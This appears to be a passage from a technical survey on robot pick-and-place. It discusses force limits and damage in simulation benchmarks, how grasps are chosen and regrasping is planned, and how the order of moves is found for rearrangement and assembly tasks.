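Light objects also offer very little resistance. Suppose the robot's elbow brushes a 150 g wine glass and sends it off a table at 0.5 m/s. This takes an average force of 1.5 N over one 0.05 s step, plus a little to overcome friction. If the table is 75 cm high, the glass hits the floor at 3.8 m/s and probably breaks. But the contact uses only about 0.02% of the robot's 7,500 N allowance. If the robot leans on a solid wall with 50 N, it reaches the limit after 150 steps without damaging anything.

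The total also depends on how often the simulator takes a reading. At ManiSkill-HAB's standard rate of 20 steps per second, 150 steps take 7.5 s. Habitat 2.0's steps last 1/30 of a second, so the same push would reach the limit in 5 s if each benchmark adds one reading per step. Although the limit is given in newtons, it applies to the sum of these readings rather than to the force on an object at any moment.

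Shukla and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 1,400 N, which they call a measure of safe execution by industry standards. Success in picking up and placing fell by 5–20%, depending on the skill. They cite an article on limiting forces at crushing points for the 1,400 N limit, so it presumably refers to the force of one contact. They apply it to a sum of up to 200 readings, which makes it much stricter for long, light contact but still allows a single knock of over 1,000 N.

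Batra and colleagues' richer test avoids some of these problems by measuring what happens to the objects. The mug's average acceleration during impact is about 14,700 m/s² when it falls on stone, about 290 m/s² when it falls on the towel, and about 13 m/s² when the robot lowers it onto stone. A limit of 500 m/s² would reject only the fall onto stone.

But a simulator may underestimate a short impact because it advances in steps. Shukla and colleagues ran their speed tests with 100 physics steps per second. If a simulator brings the mug to rest within one such step, the average acceleration over that step is only about 170 m/s², and the mug passes. The designer has to choose a limit for each kind of object that also suits the simulator, and the target pose doesn't help with that choice.

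### Does being careful make the robot less successful?

Avoiding damage can help a robot reach its goals, because it may later need the things it knocks over. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a collision penalty to the reward for driving around the apartment. They combined this driving skill with two sets of arm skills, one with the robot's base kept still and one with the base free to move. The table shows the average share of whole tasks that the robot finished.

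| Arm skills and test apartments | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed base, familiar layouts | 57.4% | 65.2% |
| Fixed base, new layout | 31.1% | 44.6% |
| Moving base, familiar layouts | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| Moving base, new layout | 36.2% | 49.2% |

The penalty helped in every case, and most in the new layout. Gu and colleagues explain that a robot trained with it is less likely to disturb its surroundings, for example by accidentally closing the fridge before putting the groceries in.

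A geometric goal gives the robot a reason to avoid disturbing an object only if the disturbance would interfere with the task. Closing a fridge door blocks the next step, but breaking a vase in the hallway doesn't, so the goal gives the robot no reason to protect the vase.

Force limits lower success rates in ManiSkill-HAB, though Shukla and colleagues conclude that controlling the robot's whole body is the larger problem. When they removed all the limits and accepted an object anywhere on the right surface, the robot completed more of each long task, but no policy finished more than 20% of the tasks.

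Another way to get careful behavior is to show the robot only careful examples. Shukla and colleagues trained three policies to imitate recorded grocery placements, using 500 demonstrations per object for each policy. One learned only from releases within 15 cm of the goal, another only from drops, and the third from an equal mixture of the two. All three received the same geometric goal, a target position for the object.

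In the training apartments, the policy that learned from careful examples placed about 3.2 objects for each one it dropped. The policy that learned from drops dropped 2.2 objects for each one it placed, and the mixed policy dropped 1.7. Shukla and colleagues suggest that opening the gripper is easier to learn than moving a seven-jointed arm into position.

So the robot learned a preference about how to act from the demonstrations that the goal didn't contain, but learned it imperfectly. After learning from careful examples alone, it still dropped about one object in four, counting only episodes with one of the two labels. Its overall success rate was 45.7%, compared with 50.3% for the mixed policy. In the validation apartments, the difference was about one percentage point, so any loss of success was probably small.

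### When the robot has to push something aside

Forbidding all contact with other objects would make some tasks impossible. A robot that picks fruit has to reach through leaves and past branches, often without seeing its target. In *SPICE*, Parayil, Greenland and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to do this by touch, using sensors on the front of the gripper. The goal is geometric, since the gripper must end up within 3 cm of a given point.

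In the hardest of Parayil and colleagues' three tasks, a horizontal branch blocks the way, and the robot has to push it down by at least 5 cm before it continues to the target. Every valid solution to this task would fail a test that required all other objects to stay still throughout the episode.

They judged conduct by whether the robot responded sensibly to contact. They stopped a trial if continuing risked damage to the branch or the sensors, for example when the robot kept pressing without changing its motion, pressed harder towards the side it was touching, or spent more than 5 s failing to get free. They counted each stopped trial as a failure, however close the gripper was to its target.

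In 170 trials with an artificial plant, the policy succeeded in all 40 with no branch in the way, 98.9% of the 90 where it had to go round a branch, and 85% of the 40 where it had to push one down. Without further training, it also succeeded in 87.5% of 40 trials on real tomato and lime plants. It had learned from 240 demonstrations by one person, after the researchers had removed failed and incorrect ones.

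For the trials in which the robot goes round a branch, Parayil and colleagues also report the peak response of the touch sensors. They average the readings over 2 s before taking the maximum, because a moving branch causes brief spikes. Averaging suits steady pressure on a flexible branch, but it would be a bad way to protect a glass, since a knock lasting 0.1 s would add only a twentieth of its strength to the average.

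Stopping a trial early protects the plant, but the success rates then measure the risk of damage rather than actual damage, because some branches in the stopped trials might have survived. A branch can also bend without breaking and still lose its fruit later, which neither the gripper's final position nor the force readings would show.

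## Does the target determine how to grasp the object?

The mug's target pose rules out some grips without specifying where the gripper should hold the mug. For example, the robot can pick the mug up from the table with one finger through the hole in the handle, but this grip won't work at the rack, where the peg has to go through the same hole.

A planner can predict this collision before the robot moves, because a grasp that doesn't slip is the same at both ends of the move. As in NovaFlow's formula, a grasp g, written in the mug's own axes, puts the gripper at T·g when the mug is at pose T. Let F(T) be the set of grasps that the arm can reach without a collision when the object is at pose T. The usable grasps are then

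G = F(T_start) ∩ F(T_target).

Qin, Wan and colleagues call the members of G shared grasps in *Learning from Planned Data to Improve Robotic Pick-and-Place Planning Efficiency* (2025). Lozano-Perez had already treated the choice of safe grasp points as part of planning a move, along with the path, in *Automatic Planning of Manipulator Transfer Movements* (1981).

### How many grasps are left?

This intersection can be small. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a simulated arm had to move a bottle between random poses on a table. A grasp drawn at random from a list of 57 was a shared grasp in 9.5% of 1,000 trials, so about five of the 57 were shared on average. With a list of 352, the rate was 6.2%, or about 22 grasps.

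Even a shared grasp can fail, because G covers only the start and end of the move. When Qin and colleagues drew grasps from the exact intersection, motion planning succeeded in only 58–69% of trials, depending on the list. In *B4P*, Leebron, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot carrying a stick through a narrow gap to a shelf. Three grasps work at the start, but only the one at the stick's centre lets the robot reach the shelf.

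In *Execution-Aware Pre-Execution Ranking for Grasp-Conditioned Robotic Placement*, Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole sequence, including the release, with 30 cans, mugs and boxes. Each test scene had eight targets and about 25 grasps per target, all of which had already passed a lifting test. At least one of these grasps completed the placement for only 50.6% of the targets. But when the robot could use any of the eight targets, at least one combination of grasp and target worked in 97.9% of scenes.

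Some of the failures come from the limited list of grasps, since a longer list might have included one that worked. Still, if a person would accept any of the eight placements but the robot receives only one as its target, the goal is unnecessarily strict, and about half of the tasks become impossible with these grasps.

### Choosing the grasp and the placement together

A robot that picks the most secure grasp before considering the target can easily end up with a grasp outside G. *Optimizing Robotic Placement via Grasp-Dependent Feasibility Prediction* (Liu, Dazeley and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 system by Shanthi and Hermans that optimises the grasp and the placement in one calculation. In clutter, the system placed objects successfully more often than methods that plan the pick first.

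B4P also plans the arm's motion while it chooses the grasp and placement. It grows search trees through the arm's possible joint angles, some from possible grasps and others from possible placements, until two of them meet. Few pairs could connect if both trees had to use the same grasp, so B4P allows different grasps at first. When two trees connect, it recalculates the placement for the grasp at the start of the motion, then tries to repair any collisions this causes.

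The 2026 system by Liu and colleagues instead ranks combinations before any planning. For each grasp and target, a network estimates

P(success) = P(a path exists) × P(success, given a path).

For targets where at least one grasp worked, the top-ranked grasp succeeded 79.7% of the time. Running a full motion planner on every grasp and taking the fastest path succeeded 59.7% of the time and took 32 seconds per target, compared with 0.03 seconds for the ranking. The planner probably did worse because a collision-free path doesn't guarantee that the object stays in place after the robot lets go. Across all targets, including those that no grasp could reach, the top-ranked grasp succeeded about 40% of the time.

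Liu and colleagues then used the network on a different, real arm without retraining it. The robot completed 13 of 27 placements, including 5 of 9 with a mug. In 11 cases it never started, because none of the five top-ranked candidates passed the planning checks.

An unneeded detail in a target pose restricts the grasp. For example, turning a can about its axis doesn't change how it looks on the table, but it changes where the gripper has to be. Liu and colleagues therefore considered each grasp at 12 rotations of the can. A target pose with a fixed rotation would have allowed only one of the 12.

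Pan and colleagues point out that a grasp can itself be a relational placement, with the gripper as the moved object and the mug as the anchor. A system like TAX-Pose can therefore learn from demonstrations both where the gripper goes on the mug and where the mug goes on the rack. But if it predicts the two separately, they may be incompatible. For example, a grip on the handle may be impossible to combine with a pose on the peg, even if each matches a demonstration.

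### When no grasp works at both ends

If no grasp works at both the object's starting pose and its target pose, the robot has to put the object down along the way and pick it up again with a different grip. *Regrasping* (Tournassoud, Lozano-Pérez and Mazer, 1987) proposed a method in which an arm with a two-jaw gripper places the object on a table top between grasps.

Suppose the mug starts upside down on the table and the robot knows three grips.

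| Grip | Upside down on table | Upright on table | On the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, one finger through the hole | Works | Works | Peg is in the way |
| Rim, one finger inside the mug | Rim is against the table | Works | Works |
| Around the base, from the base end | Works | Table is in the way | Base faces away from the robot |

No grip works both at the start and on the rack. But the robot can take the upside-down mug by the handle, roll its wrist half a turn and stand the mug upright. It can then grip the rim and hang the mug up. In general, a sequence of poses T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ is possible only if every neighbouring pair has a shared grasp:

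F(Tᵢ) ∩ F(Tᵢ₊₁) ≠ ∅ for every i.

Classic planners sample stable resting poses and grasps, connect the poses that share a grasp, and search the resulting graph for a route. *Planning of regrasp operations* (1999) does part of the calculation in advance and the rest quickly when the robot needs a plan. Saut, Gharbi and colleagues use a second hand (*Planning pick-and-place tasks with two-hand regrasping*, 2010). Wan, Mason and colleagues developed a planner general enough for thousands of experiments with arbitrary object models (*Improving regrasp algorithms to analyze the utility of work surfaces*, 2015). *Regrasp Maps for Sequential Manipulation Planning* (2025) deals with puzzles in which the number and locations of the intermediate placements are not known in advance.

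A graph search can miss a solution that lies between its samples. Qin, Wan and Harada (2026), in *Differentiable Object Pose Connectivity Metrics for Regrasp Sequence Optimization*, therefore adjust the intermediate poses continuously. A network assigns each combination of object pose and grasp an energy E(T, g), which is low if the arm can probably reach the grasp without a collision. The connection between two poses has the score

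Q(Tₐ, T_b) = −log Σ_g exp(−E(Tₐ, g) − E(T_b, g)),

where a lower score means a better connection. If one grasp has a total energy of 1 and no other grasp comes close, Q is about 1. With three such grasps, it is about −0.1. Because Q changes smoothly when an intermediate pose shifts or turns, the program can improve the pose step by step, even before any grasp works at both ends.

The program adds half the squared difference between neighbouring scores to the sum of the scores along a sequence, because a good connection could otherwise offset a broken one. For example, scores of 0 and 6 have the same sum as 3 and 3, but the added term is 18 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The program starts with one intermediate pose and adds another, up to five, only if it finds no valid sequence.

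Qin and colleagues tested the planner on 50 problems per object, all of which required at least one regrasp. It found valid sequences for about 95% of the problems with a bunny figure, about half of those with a bottle and 10% of those with a mug. Qin and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because the bunny has seven stable resting poses, the bottle five and the mug two. In a separate test on ten mug problems with a known one-step solution, 71–84% of the proposed intermediate poses worked, so many of the other mug problems may have had no solution on a bare table.

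A suitable fixture can let an object rest in more poses. In *Soft Regrasping Tool Inspired by Jamming Gripper* (2025), a robot presses a pyramid-shaped object into a soft jig filled with granules to make a dent, and removing the air hardens the jig around it. The robot then drops a part into the dent, uses a camera to check how it came to rest, and picks it up again for assembly. A robot can also regrasp an object within its hand. *Bimanual Regrasp Planning and Control for Active Reduction of Object Pose Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes pick-and-place sequences from continuous regrasps, in which the object rolls or slides in the fingers.

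### What simulated grasping hides

Many tests of geometric goals leave out the problem of how to grasp the object. RPDiff's simulated tests had no robot. In Habitat 2.0, nearby objects snap into the gripper, so the robot doesn't have to find a grasp that suits the object's shape. Szot and colleagues argue that grasping, moving an object within the hand and releasing it are open research problems, and that methods for them should mature in simpler settings first.

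To allow physical grasping in ManiSkill-HAB, Shukla and colleagues had to add handles to the collision models of the fridge and the kitchen drawers, although the snapping gripper had worked without them.

In apartments from the training set, the robot used a separate policy for each object and picked up 82% of objects in TidyHouse and 67% in the grocery task. In TidyHouse, the robot must pick up and place five objects, and 66% of placements succeeded. If these steps were independent, the robot would finish the task about 4.5% of the time. If picking up never failed, this would rise to about 12%.

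How to grasp an object depends heavily on its shape. The gripper can hold a cracker box only across its narrowest side. A policy trained on all the objects picked up the box in 29% of TidyHouse attempts, while a policy trained on the box alone succeeded in 72%. Most of the difference came from failures to grip the box and from excessive collisions.

Real grasping can also make a goal unreachable in a particular room. A policy that closed the fridge in 87% of attempts in the training apartments never succeeded in the validation apartments, where the open door was against a wall and the arm couldn't reach the handle. Shukla and colleagues note that this problem doesn't occur with snapping.

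### Fetching from shelves and baskets

In *FetchBench*, Han, Parakh and colleagues (2024) tested grasping on 6,000 simulated tasks with tables, shelves, drawers and baskets. The robot had to move an unfamiliar object from its surroundings into the free space nearby without displacing other objects much, but it didn't have to place the object in any particular pose.

In the standard pipeline, a network proposes grasps from a point cloud, and a motion planner moves the gripper to one of them and then takes the object out. This pipeline succeeded in 13% of tasks. The best method succeeded in 20%, using the same pipeline to reach and grasp the object but a learned policy to take it out. Policies that learned the whole task from demonstrations succeeded in less than 2%.

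To find the weak points, Han and colleagues replaced parts of the pipeline with perfect information. They used two motion planners, CuRobo and RRT-Connect.

| Grasps | Scene geometry | CuRobo | RRT-Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | From cameras | 9% | 13% |
| Predicted | Exact | 34% | 28% |
| Known to be good | From cameras | 19% | 31% |
| Known to be good | Exact | 67% | 53% |

Better grasps and better geometry each helped, but the robot needed both to succeed in more than half of the tasks. Even then, CuRobo failed to find a path to the object in 14% of tasks and a path out in another 9%. The object slipped from the gripper in a further 10%. Han and colleagues explain that the grasp labels came from objects in free space, which can shift to fit the gripper, whereas an object that shifts on a crowded shelf may hit its neighbours.

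On a real arm, the pipeline with RRT-Connect succeeded in 21% of 167 tasks. It succeeded in 38% of the tasks on tables but only about 13% of those on shelves and in baskets. Slipping objects, failed planning, unexpected collisions and missing grasp proposals each caused roughly a quarter of the failures.

The simulation results leave out the hardest cases, because Han and colleagues removed every task in which the arm could not reach any known grasp without a collision. *SceneReplica* (Khargonkar, Allu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for real robots, similarly uses only objects that fit the gripper, in places the arm can reach. But it counts successful grasps separately from completed deliveries, so its results can show how often a robot picks up an object and then loses it.

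### Grasps that work but that nobody wants

In all these tests, a grasp is good enough if the arm can reach it and the object arrives. A person may care about more than that. Some people wouldn't want a gripper's finger inside a cup they are about to drink from. Someone taking a mug of hot coffee from a robot would want the handle free, and someone unpacking groceries wouldn't want a squashed packet of biscuits. If W is the set of grasps that the person would accept, the robot needs a grasp in

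G ∩ W.

This set can be empty even when the robot can complete the task. In the mug example, the only grip that works at the rack puts a finger inside the mug. If the person objects to that, regrasping doesn't help, because the robot still has to use this grip for the last move. It would need either a different target or another way to hold the mug, such as a wide gripper around the outside.

When a robot hands someone a mug, it can bring the mug to the same target pose whether it holds the handle or the body. A score based on the mug's pose is therefore the same for both grips, although only holding the body leaves the handle free for the person.

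With a soft package, the robot also has to choose how far to close the gripper. Qin and colleagues describe a grasp by the gripper's pose and its opening width. A rigid mug stops the fingers at its surface, so the pose determines the width. Suppose a 500 g packet of biscuits is 60 mm wide and pushes back with 2 N for every millimetre the fingers squeeze it. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 N to hold the packet's weight. Closing the gripper to 57 mm gives 6 N, which is enough, while closing it to 45 mm gives 30 N and might crush the biscuits. The gripper's pose and the packet's target pose are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the width.

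Demonstrations could convey the person's wishes if the robot learns the grasp as a relational placement and the demonstrator always holds the cup from the outside. The person could also state their wishes in words. Qin and colleagues mention a system that uses a large language model to choose from a fixed list of grasps.

An engineer can also delete unwanted grasps from the list in advance. Because the grasps are defined in the object's own axes, a rule such as "no fingers inside the cup" removes the same grasps wherever the cup stands. But on average only about five of the 57 bottle grasps were usable for a given move, and if those are all on the bottle's neck, a rule against touching the neck would remove them all.

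## Does the target determine the order of moves?

Suppose the robot has to rearrange three mugs. Mug A belongs on the peg where B hangs, B belongs on the peg where C hangs, and C belongs on an empty shelf. The three target poses don't specify an order, but if the robot moves each mug only once, it must move C first, then B, then A.

A planner can find this order with a dependency graph. The graph has a node for each object, and an arrow runs from A to B if B occupies A's target. In this example, arrows run from A to B and from B to C. A mug with no outgoing arrow can go straight to its target. The planner then deletes that mug and the arrows pointing to it, and repeats the search. If the arrows never form a loop, there is always such a mug, so the planner can find a complete order. More than one order may work. For example, three mugs bound for three empty pegs have no arrows between them,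 so the robot can move them in any of the six possible orders.

### When objects have to exchange places

Now suppose C belongs on A's peg instead of the shelf. The arrows form a cycle, and no mug can reach its target until another has left. The robot has to put one of them in a buffer, a temporary resting place such as the table:

1. A goes to the table.
2. C goes to A's old peg.
3. B goes to C's old peg.
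4. A goes from the table to B's old peg.

The robot needs four moves for three mugs. It could equally have started with B or C, so the target poses require an extra move but don't determine which mug the robot moves twice.

Han, Stiffler and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity Results and Fast Methods for Optimal Tabletop Rearrangement with Overhand Grasps*, worked out the general rule. They assume that the objects aren't stacked, that the robot picks each one up from above and lifts it over the others, and that the buffers are off the table. If n objects have to move, the smallest possible number of moves is

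n + f,

where f is the size of the smallest set of objects whose removal breaks every cycle in the graph (a minimum feedback vertex set). If the robot puts fewer than f objects in buffers, at least one cycle remains, and every object in it waits for another. Once the right f objects are in buffers, the others can go to their targets one by one, which also clears the targets of the objects in the buffers.

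For example, suppose a tray's target covers two plates, and both plates' targets lie where the tray stands. The graph has two cycles, and the tray belongs to both. The robot needs four moves if it sets the tray aside first, and five if it sets the plates aside first. But this count weights all moves equally, so setting the tray aside comes out better even if six full glasses are standing on it.

Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time for every large problem. This hardly matters for the number of objects in a typical household task, since Han and colleagues solved problems with over 30 objects exactly in a few seconds.

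Even when no object is in another's way, the order of moves can change how far the arm travels, though not the number of moves. In simulations with interchangeable objects, a random solution made the arm travel about 1.9 times the shortest distance with 10 objects and 6 times with 200. Every solution ends in the same arrangement, but the extra travel can make the job take longer.

### How much buffer space is enough?

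A robot with room to set aside only one object at a time may be unable to finish a task, however many moves it makes. *On Minimizing the Number of Running Buffers for Tabletop Rearrangement* (Gao, Feng and Yu, 2021) therefore counts how many objects must be in buffers, or temporary positions, at the same time. If the mugs in each of ten pairs have to swap places, the robot needs ten extra moves but room for only one mug, because it can finish each swap before starting the next.

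Thin objects can need far more buffer space. Suppose six knives lie side by side, and the target is to have them all turned by 90° in the same area. Every target crosses every starting position, so five knives have to be in buffers before the sixth can go to its target. Round objects of equal size are easier. Gao and colleagues constructed arrangements in which the number of buffers needed grows with the square root of the number of objects, but it stayed small in random arrangements of up to 100 cylinders covering up to 40% of the table.

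Using less buffer space can require more moves. In one example, a robot needs at least three extra moves, but it needs four if its buffers have room for only two objects. Such conflicts seem to be rare, since only one occurred in about 150 random problems with cylinders.

Finding the smallest number of buffers is also NP-hard. In *Minimizing Running Buffers for Tabletop Object Rearrangement*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) extended this result from abstract graphs to arrangements that can occur on a table. Their algorithms still handle over a hundred objects, partly because they don't have to compare every order. The set of objects that have left their starting places determines which of them are in buffers, namely those whose targets are still blocked, regardless of the order in which they left. With 20 objects, there are about a million such sets but more than two billion billion orders.

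The need for buffers also depends on whether the goal treats identical objects as interchangeable. If two identical mugs must swap places, the robot needs three moves and a buffer, and the scene ends up looking exactly as it did before. If either mug may go in either place, the robot doesn't have to move anything. Giving each mug its own target pose can therefore add moves that the person didn't ask for. In random tests with interchangeable cylinders covering 40–60% of the table, Gao and colleagues found that the robot needed less than one buffer on average.

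All these results assume that the robot can lift objects over one another. In a tightly packed box, there is often no room for the fingers, so the robot has to push. Song and Boularias (2019), in *Object Rearrangement with Nested Nonprehensile Manipulation Actions*, search for an order of pushes, simulate how each push displaces the other objects, and treat objects that have reached their targets as fixed obstacles. The robot can fill the box row by row, starting at the edge. It can also push objects in a line, although this was practical with only two at a time. A robot that could pick up the same objects from above could fill the box in many other orders, so the possible orders depend on the robot as well as on the target.

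### Gravity adds arrows

Suppose a red, a green and a blue block lie apart on a table, and the robot has to stack them at an empty spot, with red at the top and blue at the bottom. No block occupies another's target, so the dependency graph has no arrows. But five of the six orders fail, because a block can't stay in its target pose without the block beneath it. The planner has to add an arrow from each block to the one that will support it. Supports in the starting arrangement also affect the order. If a cup is standing on a plate, the cup normally has to move before the plate.

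Because of these arrows, a small change in the target can add several moves. Suppose the robot has to reverse a stack of three blocks. If the new stack may stand 20 cm away, three moves are enough, because the robot can start with the top block and move each one directly to its place in the new stack. If the new stack has to stand exactly where the old one was, the robot must first put all three blocks aside, so it needs six moves. A person who only wanted the order reversed would probably prefer the three-move solution, but a target pose in the old location rules it out.

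### Taking the finished product apart

The parts of an assembled product can block one another even if no part's target overlaps any object's starting position. For example, a cake has to go into its box before the lid goes on. This order can be worked out from the target poses of the cake and the lid, but only if their shapes are also known.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Assemble Them All*, extract the order by taking a CAD model of the finished product apart in simulation and reversing the steps. Working backwards is easier because a part inside a finished product can usually move in only a few directions, whereas a loose part can move anywhere but has to reach one exact pose. The program works as follows:

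1. It pushes each part in six directions in turn, and can also try to rotate it. Contact with the other parts guides the movement, so a washer slides along its shaft even if the push is slightly askew.
2. If a part comes free, the program records its path and removes it.
3. It repeats this with the remaining parts. It tries a single push on every part before it tries longer sequences, because a part that doesn't move is usually just blocked by another one.

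The method found complete sequences for 97.9% of products with three or more parts. It found them for 76.7% of products with at least 50 parts, compared with 53.8% for the best earlier geometric method. Some products can't come apart one piece at a time. In one puzzle, a block has to turn while another rises, and an extended version of the program solved it by trying combinations of parts. The method relies on the parts being rigid, so reversing the steps wouldn't be reliable for a buckle that has to bend before it locks.

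*Assemble Them All* ignores gravity, so a half-finished product may float in mid-air. *ASAP* (Tian, Willis and colleagues, 2023) adds a support surface and a limit on how many parts the robot can hold in place. Whenever the program removes a part, it simulates what happens to the rest. If another part falls, it marks that part as held and restarts the simulation. It rejects the removal if the robot would have to hold more parts than the limit allows.

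The table shows how often four methods found a feasible sequence for 240 test products with the larger of two computing budgets. The ASAP system chooses the next part to remove using either a neural network or a simple rule that prefers parts furthest from the centre.

| Method | 2 parts held | 3 parts held | 4 parts held |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, neural network | 67.1% | 76.3% | 82.1% |
| ASAP, outermost part first | 66.7% | 74.2% | 80.8% |
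| Assemble Them All | 30.4% | 46.3% | 56.7% |
| Random order | 27.9% | 43.3% | 55.4% |

With gravity switched on, Assemble Them All did barely better than choosing parts at random. The neural network added at most about two percentage points to the simple rule. The number of parts the robot could hold mattered more, so the same target allows more orders if the robot has more hands.

More recent work still uses disassembly. In *WorkBenchMark*, Ma et al. (2026) use it as the baseline for a benchmark of LEGO structures, from simple stacks to interlocking bricks. They note that learned planners, including large language models, typically can't guarantee that a sequence is physically possible. *WRAP* (2026) divides an assembly among several robots, but it takes the dependency graph as an input, so something else has to work out which parts come first.

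### Searching for an order in point clouds

These planners need the objects' exact shapes and poses, which a robot clearing a dinner table doesn't have. In *Planning from Point Clouds over Continuous Actions for Multi-object Rearrangement*, Saha, Li and colleagues describe SPOT, a system that searches for the order of moves using only a segmented point cloud of the scene.

SPOT represents each move as an object plus a rigid motion, and predicts the result by applying that motion to the object's points. There are too many possible motions to try them all, so two networks propose moves. One estimates which objects the robot could move next. The other, a version of TAX-Pose that can give several answers, suggests places to put them, such as a cup on a plate or in a bowl. Both learned from examples of single moves. For the table-clearing task, about 150 examples came from videos of a person moving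 dishes. The videos didn't have to show the goal the robot would later receive.

The prediction is wrong if other objects move too. For example, if the robot picks up a plate with a cup on it, the cup will probably fall, but in the predicted cloud it stays in mid-air. A third network therefore estimates how far the real result of a move would differ from the prediction. It learned this by comparing the predicted and actual clouds for moves that a robot had carried out.

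SPOT then uses A* search, which repeatedly extends the most promising plan found so far. It ranks plans by

f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the moves already in the plan and h is a rough estimate of how far the scene still is from the goal. The cost increases with each move, and also with predicted collisions, with moves that the third network considers unreliable, and with moves unlike those in the examples. For stacking blocks, h is the number of blocks out of place. For clearing the table, it is the total horizontal distance of the dishes from a plate.

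The search ends when a predicted cloud passes a goal test, a yes-or-no function written by hand for each task. In the stacking task, the function estimates the blocks' positions from the cloud and checks that they are aligned and in the right order. In the table-clearing task, it checks that, seen from above, the centre of every dish is close enough to the centre of one plate. Neither test specifies a target pose for each object, so SPOT has to find the final poses as well as the order. The table-clearing test would apparently accept a plate balanced on a cup, but SPOT probably avoids such stacks because its networks were trained on sensible ones.

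With three blocks and ten suggested placements for each, there are 30 possible first moves. SPOT doesn't move the same block twice in a row, so each later move has 20 options, which gives 240,000 possible sequences of four moves. On average, SPOT generated about 1,700 scenes and took 49 seconds to find a four-move plan.

Saha and colleagues compared SPOT with a version of it that always takes the most promising next move and never backtracks, and with a 3D diffusion policy trained on 23 demonstrations of the stacking task. The table shows how often a simulated robot completed the stack, grouped by the number of moves in the shortest solution.

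| Method | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 78% | 58% | 30% |
| Most promising next move | 43% | 7% | 0% |
| 3D diffusion policy | 13% | 0% | 0% |

The version that never goes back probably fails because taking apart a wrong stack doesn't put any block in its proper place, so the necessary first moves appear to make no progress. HACMan's greedy policy had a similar problem with flipping single objects.

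SPOT's success rate also falls as tasks get longer, and faster than it would if errors were independent. In that case, a success rate of 78% over two moves would correspond to about 61% over four. Across all the stacking tasks, SPOT found a plan in 88% of cases, but the robot completed only 63%. SPOT doesn't replan after a mistake, but Saha and colleagues suggest adding this as an improvement.

On a real table with plates, bowls and a cup, SPOT found a plan for all 14 starting arrangements, and the robot completed 12. Without the network that suggests which object to move, SPOT found 13 plans and the robot completed 9. The network made little difference in the stacking task, where planning succeeded 88% of the time with it and 86% without it. The search apparently finds most of the order without this network, provided it has good suggestions for where objects can go.

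SPOT also did slightly better than *Points2Plans*, an earlier planner, at packing blocks into a cupboard. SPOT found a plan every time and completed 84% of 500 trials. These trials used only five scenes, and the two systems' definitions of success differed slightly.

Several household benchmarks don't test whether a robot can work out the order of moves. In their long tasks, Gu and colleagues and ManiSkill-HAB both give the robot the sequence of skills in advance, so it doesn't have to discover that the fridge must be open before it can take out an apple. The success rates measure only how well the robot carries out that sequence.

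### Orders that only a person cares about

In the cases so far, the wrong order stops the robot from finishing or makes something fall over. A person may also want a particular order when other orders are physically possible. If a dirty mug is on the table and belongs on the rack, the person presumably wants the robot to wash it first. But moving it straight to the rack takes fewer moves and leaves it in the same pose, so a planner that minimises the number of moves will never take it to the sink.

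Putting away shopping raises the same issue. Suppose a robot has five items to put away, including a bag of frozen peas, and each item has a free place. The robot can put them away in 120 orders, only 24 of which start with the peas. All 120 orders lead to the same final poses, so comparing the result with the target can't show whether the peas thawed while the robot was arranging tins. The order also determines which items are still out if the robot stops halfway, so someone with a toddler would want it to put the knives away before the spoons.

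A person can express some of these wishes by adding arrows to the dependency graph. The planner can treat "peas before tins", for example, like any other arrow. But an added arrow can conflict with the physical ones. Suppose a person wants the red mug on its peg before the blue mug goes on the blue peg, but the blue mug is hanging on the red mug's peg. The robot then has to put the blue mug aside first, which takes an extra move. If the person doesn't want the robot to touch the blue mug until the red one is in place, the task is impossible.

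Washing is harder to represent in the graph. An arrow can order two moves, but if the list of targets contains only the rack, the graph has no washing step for an arrow to point to.

### Adding intermediate targets

The person could add the missing step as an intermediate target, such as a pose with the mug under the tap, before the pose on the rack. The robot would then take the mug to the sink, but it could reach that pose without the water running, so it would still need a separate test for cleanliness before moving on.

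Intermediate targets also shift work from the planner to the person. To specify the exchange of three mugs as a series of arrangements, the person has to notice the cycle, choose which mug to set aside and find a place for it. The specification also grows, from 30 numbers for a final arrangement of five objects to 120 for a series of four complete arrangements.

Much of this extra detail restricts the robot unnecessarily. The exact location of a buffer rarely matters, but an intermediate target specifies one, and the robot gets stuck if that spot is occupied. A full sequence of single-object targets also fixes the whole order. A person who only wants the peas put away before the bread would accept 60 of the 120 possible orders, but the sequence allows only one.

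As with motion targets from generated videos, a fixed sequence can rule out a better solution. Saha and colleagues contrast SPOT with an earlier planner by Simeonov and colleagues. Both work from point clouds, but the earlier planner needs a plan outline with rigid motions as subgoals, and SPOT does not. In one table-clearing task, SPOT found a plan one move shorter than the person's demonstration. The shorter plan is better if the person's extra move had no purpose, but if that move had been to take the dishes to the sink for washing, the plan would have omitted a necessary step.

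Demonstrations could in principle teach the robot to stop at the sink, but not with SPOT's current design. Its networks generate each move from the current point cloud alone, and a clean mug beside the sink has the same point cloud as a dirty one. To choose between the tap and the rack, the robot would have to remember whether it had already washed the mug, or see the dirt.
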